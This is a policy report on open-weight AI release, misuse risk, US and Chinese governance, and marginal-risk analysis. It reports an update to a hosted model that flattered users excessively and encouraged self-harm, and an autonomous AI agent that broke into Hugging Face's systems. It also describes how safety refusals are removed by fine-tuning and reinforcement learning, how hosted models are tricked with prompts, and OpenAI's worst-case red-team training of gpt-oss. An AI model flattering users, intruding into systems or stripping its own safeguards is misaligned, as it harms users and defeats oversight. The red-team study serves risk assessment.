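# Open-Weight Model Release and the Control of Misuse Risks from Dangerous AI Capabilities

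## What publishing model weights changes

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT series are hosted models, which users access through the provider's servers while the company keeps the weights. Governments care about the difference because a model that writes good software may also be good at finding flaws in it, and a model that helps biologists may help someone develop a pathogen. The provider of a hosted model can watch for such uses and cut them off, but a developer that has published the weights cannot do this for copies that other people run.

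A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well, and they then determine how it turns any input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts weights at the centre of the debate on openness because they hold what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments. Once the weights are published, anyone can get a copy by downloading them.

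### From internal use to full openness

Release is a matter of degree. The most closed option is for a developer to keep a model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. A developer can allow more access by hosting the model in an app, and more still by offering an API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on a small set of their own data, while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

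Gated downloads and open-weight releases both give people outside the developer copies of the weights. A gated download is limited to people who apply or accept special terms, while anyone can download open weights. Fully open systems also include their training data and code. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) gives EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo as examples of fully open systems, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and fully open because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

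A developer can also move along this range over time. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing the model (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). The Beijing company Moonshot AI opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

Many people call all of these downloadable models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with the source code needed to rebuild the program, under a licence with few conditions. Downloaded weights are closer to a finished program, which users can run and modify but cannot rebuild from scratch because the developer has withheld the training data and often the training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition of the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open-source licences,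 and found that none came with the account of its training data that the definition asks for.

Licences also differ. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits the company with consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source". Licence restrictions matter to businesses that a court can reach, but they matter much less for controlling misuse, where the main question is whether strangers can obtain the weights. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence prohibited it.

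### What the developer gives up

The first thing a developer loses by publishing a model's weights is the ability to recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then used in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched everyone back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released four months later. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to undo the release. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues judge that this is a real barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to motivated people,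 who can find a copy elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Publishing weights also removes central monitoring. A hosted provider can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse in their requests and close accounts. When someone runs a model on their own machine, the developer can't see how it is used. This also weakens the evidence on misuse. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle to trace where open models spread and what people do with them, so a short list of known incidents may mean that misuse is rare or that much of it goes undetected.

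Anyone with the weights can also change what the model does. Fine-tuning can teach it legal drafting or a minority language, but also harmful skills. This has already happened at scale with image models. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Finally, publishing the weights lets users remove or weaken safeguards, the measures that stop or discourage harmful use. Some safeguards, such as filters that scan requests and answers, sit outside the model, and a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Others, chiefly the refusal of dangerous requests, are trained into the weights, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Özcan and colleagues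 cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to harmless work. A later section covers how hard developers can make deliberate removal.

Hosted models are still not secure. Users trick them with cleverly worded prompts into answering forbidden requests, and a thief who copied a company's secret weights would have the model without any of the provider's controls. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. If a hosted model's safeguards fail, the provider can still patch them, which it cannot do for copies of published weights that others have downloaded.

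### What users gain

The clearest benefit is privacy. A hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send its records to another company. This mattered to Hugging Face in July 2026, when its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of an autonomous AI agent that had broken into parts of its systems. Commey recounts that the hosted models they tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the job on GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran itself, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials or attack code outside the company. This is one incident, told by the victim, and the providers that refused are unnamed, so it cannot show how often hosted safeguards hinder defenders. But running a model privately, which protected Hugging Face's files, also prevents the outside monitoring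 that governments want, and a rule that made such monitoring possible would end that privacy.

The savings from open-weight models are harder to estimate. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and the figure describes the extreme case. Meta estimated that running its own largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, on one's own infrastructure cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. Buyers who run a model themselves but rarely use it may save nothing, since they pay for hardware and staff even when it is idle.

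Local control means a supplier cannot change, reprice or withdraw a model that a business or government depends on. It also lets people use a model without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone.

Published weights let researchers run experiments that an API does not allow, such as examining the model's internal workings or testing how it behaves after hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its day. Publishing weights also helps competition, because a start-up can build on a published model and avoid the cost of training one. By 2025, more than half of commercially available foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) were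 open-weight, according to *AI openness*, a summary of an OECD policy primer.

The benefits of open-weight models are real, but nobody has measured their total economic value well. Özcan and colleagues searched for studies of the models' economic effect but found few, so they relied on comparisons, including an econometric estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. The comparison is loose because programmers can read and repair source code line by line, which nobody can do with weights.

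### Downloading a model and running it

Not everyone can run a published model, because its weights must fit in the memory of the processors that do the arithmetic for it to run at a useful speed. OpenAI stored gpt-oss-120b at roughly half a byte per parameter, so its 117 billion parameters take up about 60 GB. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that the model runs on a single 80 GB processor, a standard part in data centres. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 GB, which a good laptop has.

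Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its published files come to 1.56 terabytes. Just loading them takes twenty of those 80 GB processors. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends clusters of "64 or more accelerators", meaning processors built for AI work, for running the model efficiently. A smaller group of the newest chips, which have more memory, can load it, but few people own even that. Commey observes that "downloadable" is still far from "usable" for anyone without such equipment.

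People can avoid much of the hardware problem by renting access to a model. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $15 per million output tokens. Their customers are using a hosted model again and give up some privacy, but they can move to another host if one refuses. Smaller versions of a model also help because they need less hardware. DeepSeek published six alongside R1, made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hardware therefore holds back a lone amateur who wants to run the largest models in secret, but it is a minor obstacle to a state or a well-funded criminal group.

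### How far open models lag behind hosted ones

At the end of 2026, the lag between the release of a hosted model and that of an open-weight model that performs as well is a matter of months. If it were years, most of the security question would be theoretical, because hosted models would have shown what a capability could do long before anyone could download it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on December 3 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available hosted models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

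He took each major open-weight model's score and found the first day on which a public hosted model had scored as high. The scores come from the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. The technique estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, so it can compare models that were given different tests.

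Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the same gap stood at 93 days, simply because another 29 days had passed. Ergo scored 323, matching the earlier Claude Fable 5, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. Measured on the day of release, the lags Raschka reports show no steady trend:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
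|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them, knowingly or not, to the public tests. If so, an index that relies heavily on those tests understates the lag.

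A single score also averages over different skills. In Moonshot AI's results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 by 42 points to 35 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, but lost by 43.5 to 53.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Moonshot also conceded "a noticeable gap in user experience". A model that is three months behind overall can therefore be level in one dangerous skill and far behind in another. Evaluators measure the lag in cyber capability separately.

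Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use, and he points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The lag would be longer if measured from those private results. The extra time mainly helps the company that has the model and any government or defender it tells.

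## Whether fast innovation, security restrictions and open release conflict

While open-weight models trail hosted ones by only months, governments tend to want three things from AI policy. The first is fast innovation, in which domestic companies build more capable models sooner and people use them widely. The second is security restrictions, rules meant to deny a capability to certain actors, such as hostile states, criminals or terrorists. The third is open release, in which developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Pursuing all three becomes a problem when a model has a dangerous capability, meaning one that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm.

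Many people suspect that a government can't have all of this at once, but they usually assert the conflict without going through its steps. A reconstruction of the argument needs four premises:

1. Innovation policy brings dangerous capabilities sooner.
2. Open release gives a model's capabilities to everyone who can run it.
3. A security restriction works only if it denies the capability to certain actors.
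4. Nobody can undo publication.

A dangerous model cannot be both published and restricted. Once its weights are published, the people a government wanted to keep away from the model can get it too, and the government cannot retrieve their copies by making a rule later.

The argument also assumes that at least one user the government wants to exclude can run the model. If none of them had the hardware or the money to rent it, a developer could publish the weights and the government could still deny them the capability. The conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about innovation. That premise explains why the problem is urgent, since a dangerous model has to exist before anyone can publish it. A country that slowed its AI companies would face the same conflict between openness and restriction later, perhaps over a foreign model.

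A better-known trilemma has a similar shape but different aims. In February 2026, Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *The AI Trilemma* in *Foreign Affairs*. Its three aims are national security, economic security and societal security. In a June 2026 interview, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Mallaby described policymakers who are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive. Open release isn't among those aims. He treats it as a threat to national security and would give it up for the most dangerous models, but a government that values open release would lose something it wants by doing so. Mallaby also wants an agreement with China to keep such models away from criminals and terrorists, and would loosen some chip controls to get it.

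### How well the premises hold

The Trump administration accepts that innovation and danger are linked, at least for hacking. Its July 2025 strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*), is mostly about speeding up AI, but it predicts that as AI systems get better at coding, "their utility as tools of both cyber offense and defense will expand". It also warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattack and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

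But innovation includes both training more capable models, which can create new dangers, and getting hospitals and factories to use existing ones, which mostly doesn't. The administration identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main obstacle to getting value from AI. Mallaby doubts that having the strongest model will decide the race with China, because companies need data centres, electricity and answers about legal liability before they can use it. If he is right, a government could get much of the economic gain from innovation without speeding up the arrival of the next dangerous capability. The premise holds for a race to build the strongest model but is much weaker for a policy of spreading AI through the economy.

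Open release gives everyone access to a model, but not everyone who can download it can do harm with it. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. An attacker also needs the expertise to use the model to find vulnerabilities and then exploit them. Webster therefore asks whether any groups with the skills, computers and motive to attack China are held back only by the lack of a better open model, and answers "maybe and maybe not".

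*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a more confident view from a senior engineer at Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, who thinks publication changes little for China's security. The engineer argues that most people lack the computing power to use the models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models of its own. But the engineer works for a company that publishes weights, and the argument doesn't account for companies that rent out access to models such as Kimi K3. Some attacks also don't need scale, since a criminal group trying to break into one company's network can tolerate a slow model. So the premise is close to true for a state or a well-funded gang and much less true for an amateur, at least with the largest models.

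The premise that nobody can undo publication is the strongest of the four. Access to a hosted model, by contrast, can be withdrawn. Mallaby recounts a large cyberattack in Mexico that used Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted models and ended when the companies cut the attackers off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. No government could do the same to the open-weight model Kimi K3. R Street, a free-market think tank, regards the June episode as a mistake that helped Chinese developers of open models and showed customers that Washington can shut off hosted models. That warning is fair, and it shows that buyers may choose open weights because governments can't shut them off, which is also why governments worry about them.

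An openly released model can become less dangerous over time, even though copies of it are permanent. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as people fix those flaws. A model that helps with a pathogen may stay dangerous for much longer, because people can't fix the body's weaknesses the way they fix software.

This bears on the premise that security restrictions work by denying someone a capability. The premise is true almost by definition, but the denial can be partial. An article in Just security, an American law and policy journal, mainly argues that export controls can no longer decide who leads in AI, but it concedes that they may delay adversaries and make the best models harder for them to get. A restriction that holds for only six months may still have served its purpose if defenders used that time.

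The larger objection is that governments want security, and restriction is only one way to get it. If the companies that make synthetic DNA turn away suspicious customers, a would-be poisoner with a helpful model still lacks the material. The conclusion still holds, since the published model remains unrestricted, but strong defences make it matter less. Some supporters of open models think publication improves security. KrASIA, a technology news outlet, quotes an interviewee named Miller who says that open weights favour defenders because the entire cybersecurity industry can adapt such models and use them without guardrails. Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 to analyse a break-in to its own systems fits this view, but it is one case, and attackers get the same freedom. Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on who is faster at finding and closing vulnerabilities, and the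 answer may differ between biology and software.

Mallaby thinks rough equality in AI between superpowers might even be stabilising, as mutual deterrence was in the Cold War, so he considers denying China a capability less important than most of Washington does. He wants denial aimed at criminals and terrorists, on the model of the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison is loose, because building a bomb takes rare material and large plants, whereas a model's weights are files that anyone can copy. His distinction does show that two people can both favour "security restrictions" with different targets in mind, and that a rule that works against one target may do nothing about the other.

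Finally, the conclusion covers only dangerous models, so a great deal of open release is unaffected. For example, a government can encourage the release of a model that diagnoses crop disease on a phone without giving up any restriction it cares about. This is less helpful to a government that wants its country's leading models to be open. General programming skill and skill at finding software flaws tend to improve together, so the models people most want to download are also the most likely to count as dangerous.

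### Four ways to combine the aims

Each of these gaps in the argument suggests a way to avoid the conflict. A government can sort models by capability, restrict another layer of the technology, change when models are published, or rely on protective measures.

Sorting by capability means that developers publish only models that aren't dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes tiers of this kind, with stricter conditions before release as capability rises and, in future, some weights available only to verified users. This fully satisfies the argument because developers publish no dangerous models, but the best models may stay closed. It also depends on testers finding out what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning, which is harder than testing it as the developer built it. And if a foreign company publishes an equally capable model, holding one back achieves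 little.

The division by layer leaves weights free and in practice restricts the advanced chips needed to train large models or run them at scale. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so a government has some hope of controlling where they go. The second premise refers to "everyone who can run it", and chip controls limit who that includes. But a country that can't get enough chips to train a leading model can download one that somebody else has trained, so every good open-weight release reduces the value of chip controls. The controls also do very little against a small criminal group, which needs few chips and can rent them.

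A government can also restrict access first and allow open release later. Selected defenders get the model early and use it to find and repair weaknesses, and the developer publishes the weights when they have finished. This works only if the danger shrinks during the wait, so it suits software flaws better than pathogens. Other developers also limit how long the wait is useful. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in four months, defenders have about four months, even if the original developer promises to wait longer.

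Protection aims to limit the harm people can do with weights that anyone can get. One form changes the model itself, for example by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data or by training refusals that survive fine-tuning. If that succeeded fully, the published model would no longer be dangerous and the conflict would disappear. The other form strengthens defences outside the model, for example with faster software repairs or checks on DNA orders. These defences also work against misuse of stolen weights and foreign models. With either form, the developer still can't see what users are doing, and Özcan and colleagues warn that openness without such oversight can make AI less safe even when the developer means well.

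Nothing stops a government from using several of these at once, and the world's two leading AI powers both do.

### The American AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It places support for open-weight models under innovation. In AGORA's copy of the plan, the administration cites benefits for start-ups, privacy and research, and also sees "geostrategic value" in American open models becoming global standards. It says the choice to publish is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should create a supportive environment, mainly by making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to get and by encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models.

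The tighter export controls, in the third pillar, concern hardware. The measures are technology to verify where advanced chips are, new controls on the components of chip-making machines, and pressure on allies to adopt matching rules. In the terms above, the plan combines the aims mainly by layer. It also includes some protection, through a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about AI threats, and through a requirement that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers.

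The plan gives little detail on sorting models by capability. Government testers are to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but the passage on open weights sets no level of danger above which a developer should keep a model closed. Jessica Brandt welcomed the evaluations in Brandt, Duffy and colleagues' *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), which collects reactions from seven Council on Foreign Relations experts. But she noted that it was unclear what would happen when an evaluation found that a model had crossed a risk threshold. That question must be settled before an open-weight model is released, although it can wait until after release for a hosted one if necessary.

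Many critics called the plan contradictory, but most were concerned with chip exports. In the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Trump's AI Action Plan Belies Contradictions Between Innovation and Security* (2025), Hyo-young Lee objects that the administration promised stronger controls at about the time it let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. Rush Doshi, another of the Council's experts, sees the same tension. According to a second Just Security article, *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the plan gives little guidance on how to weigh Nvidia's market share in China against the benefit of denying China the chips.

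In *Trump's AI Strategy Is At War With Itself*, Venkatasubramanian, Samaras and Donovan (2025), three former White House science officials, make the broader complaint that the administration was cutting the research funding and public data sets that its own innovation goals required. They favor open models, though, and think outsiders can evaluate them better than closed ones. Their article is therefore poor evidence that promoting open weights is the contradictory part of the strategy.

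Mallaby, who also contributed to the Council's collection, does criticize open weights. He credits the Biden administration with balancing three objectives: staying ahead of China, adopting AI quickly and reducing its risks. He thinks the Trump administration pursues the first two at the expense of the third, and that its support for open models is the clearest sign of this. On this account, the administration is accepting more risk in exchange for faster adoption and a stronger position against China, which is more a choice than a contradiction. Mallaby also notes that Biden's officials had themselves avoided the question of open models.

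Others think these goals are compatible. Michael Horowitz, a defence specialist in the same collection, considers the support for open models, the national security evaluations and the biosecurity measures consistent with a bipartisan approach, and worries more about whether they will receive funding. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* approves of the government supporting open development while developers decide how open to be. Just Security reports that even some AI safety advocates gave many of the recommendations qualified support.

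The defenders are right that a government can consistently control chips and promote open weights, since these are different things. The plan's statements about adversaries and open models are harder to reconcile. In the third pillar, the administration promises to prevent adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but in the first it describes open models as free for anyone in the world to download and modify. Both can be true only if the open models contain little that an adversary would want, and nothing in the open-weight passage ensures that. At the end of 2026 the tension is mild, because the best American open-weight model trails both the leading hosted models and a Chinese open-weight one. The tension will grow if the policy succeeds and American open models become the world's best.

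In 2026 the administration began restricting individual models because of their capabilities, but only hosted ones. According to Mallaby, it took control of who could use Mythos in April because of the model's hacking ability, later allowed a broader release, and then reversed itself. He calls this chaotic policymaking and points out that the administration did not restrict a comparably powerful hacking model from OpenAI. It was odd to impose emergency restrictions on models that their providers could already monitor and withdraw while maintaining a policy of encouraging open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

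### China's pairing of development and security

Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks the observers who took this as an unconditional endorsement of open-weight release overlooked the next of Xi's four points, which was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi had already linked development and security in 2014, when he called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on both. In Webster's reading, the government knows the two can conflict but insists on having both.

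So far Beijing has let the releases go ahead. Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped any of them. China benefits considerably from open models, which put its technology into workflows around the world, help its start-ups attract talent and investment, and undercut expensive American rivals. Cheung and Wang add that publishing weights lets outside developers improve Chinese models for free and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to them, which partly makes up for the chips that American controls keep out.

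They also describe open weights as a security asset. A ministry, bank or army that has a model's weights can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign provider can switch it off. Part of the security Beijing wants therefore comes from having a capability rather than denying it to others. But a Chinese ministry could hold a Chinese model's weights without the developer also releasing them to the rest of the world. Worldwide release mostly adds influence and outside help.

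According to Webster, Beijing has not decided how to strike the balance when a model is more dangerous than those released so far. He thinks dissidents using open models to organise a revolt are unlikely to change its position, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach a large audience. He finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger, although American and British government testers found that the offensive cyber capabilities of recent top Chinese models lagged significantly. A demonstration that a model could help make a biological or chemical weapon might also alarm leaders, but they could respond by requiring safeguards while keeping publication legal.

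The last possible trigger is an accident abroad. Chinese experts have told Webster that new dangers will probably appear first in American models, which would give Beijing time to block its own companies' next releases. Beijing could then allow fast innovation and open release at first, and add security restrictions once problems appeared among American users. This works only while Chinese models lag behind American ones, and only if the danger becomes visible in hosted models before Chinese developers publish something equivalent. With a lag of a few months, officials would have little time to notice a problem and write a rule.

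Cheung and Wang think Beijing is further along and is converging on "tiered governance", which sorts models by capability. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed a filing process for basic open-source technology, security assessments and export controls for frontier technology, and in principle no open release for core technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the tiered approach to ordinary audiences. Cheung and Wang acknowledge that these are proposals and signals, so their account is compatible with Webster's view that the decision was still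 open in August.

There were earlier hints that support might not last. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judged in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the government had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, but they saw no guarantee that its support would continue. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), officials discussed limits on overseas access to top models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) in July 2026. Companies can also close models for their own reasons. Earlier that year, Alibaba offered the strongest version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through an API, which Webster attributes mainly to its interest in selling cloud services. It resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

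On October 16 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through an API. The argument that innovation, security and open release conflict depends on a similar distinction between open and hosted models, but Beijing's reasons for drawing it are different. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Analysts quoted in the article speak of stopping the outflow of core technology. Such a rule protects China's secrets and competitive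 position, but might not cover a model that had learned to hack from public code.

Six days later the CCTV-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account added that AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the proposal as showing that Beijing could stop the outflow if it chose to.

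It is still unknown how the Chinese government would treat a model as good at hacking as Mythos. Mallaby imagines that DeepSeek builds one, the Chinese government asks the company to wait, and the Americans find out. He thinks the two governments might then negotiate joint limits on open-weight models within days, as Washington and Moscow did to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

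## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what is already available

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk that available models and tools already pose. If attackers can already download one dangerous model, publishing another that is no more capable adds little risk.

Marginal risk differs from total risk, which is the probability and severity of a harm from all sources, and from capability, which is what a model can do. A very capable model may add almost no risk because several like it are already available, and a weaker model may add more if it is the first that runs on a laptop.

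Marginal risk is the total risk if the developer releases the model minus the total risk if it doesn't. Only one of those two scenarios happens, so nobody can measure the difference directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

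### The 2024 framework

The usual reference for the idea is Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They worried that researchers were reaching opposite conclusions about open models because they left their comparisons unstated. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, for example, but so can the internet. Their framework has six steps:

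1. Name the threat, including how someone would carry it out and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but did not call them wrong.

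The framework's two trial analyses reached different conclusions. The first rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had tools for this and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for it. The second rated the marginal risk from sexualised fake images of real people as considerable, because fine-tuned open image models let people with no editing skill target a particular person, and had already been used against real victims. The finding on software flaws applies to the models of early 2024, so anyone relying on the framework has to repeat the analysis as models improve.

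The framework doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. It still influenced official thinking, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up marginal risk in its January 2025 draft guidance on misuse, which encourages developers to judge a model against what is already available.

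### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to estimate marginal risk in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to release gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how frequently the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) points out that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. The OpenAI team therefore acted as a determined attacker might and trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it.

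The researchers first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or cipher to recover hidden text.

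The imagined attacker had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

In biology, the team compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse requests. This version of o3 represented what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

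| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | Level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers on stages of making a biological threat | Within the margin of error of all three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Clearly better | Worse |

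SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

In hacking, the extra training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Many of the failures had little to do with security, such as mismanaging time limits or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code on their own machine, but it would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

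OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. This finding contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The team didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they underestimated what attackers could already get and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But the team's training data were limited and their software tools simple, so a patient attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run or how often it makes things up. For hacking, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the reassurance comes from the model's low ability, and the results give little evidence of what it added to other open models.

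OpenAI was also judging its own product. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the testing and that the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

The model card also shows how quickly the comparison can change. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the work, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. These releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss while it was still being tested.

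### Deciding which attacker to test for

How much a model adds also depends on who uses it. A virologist may learn nothing from a model that would save a beginner months. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should specify the attacker before they test. Otherwise, two companies may both report a small marginal risk while assuming quite different attackers.

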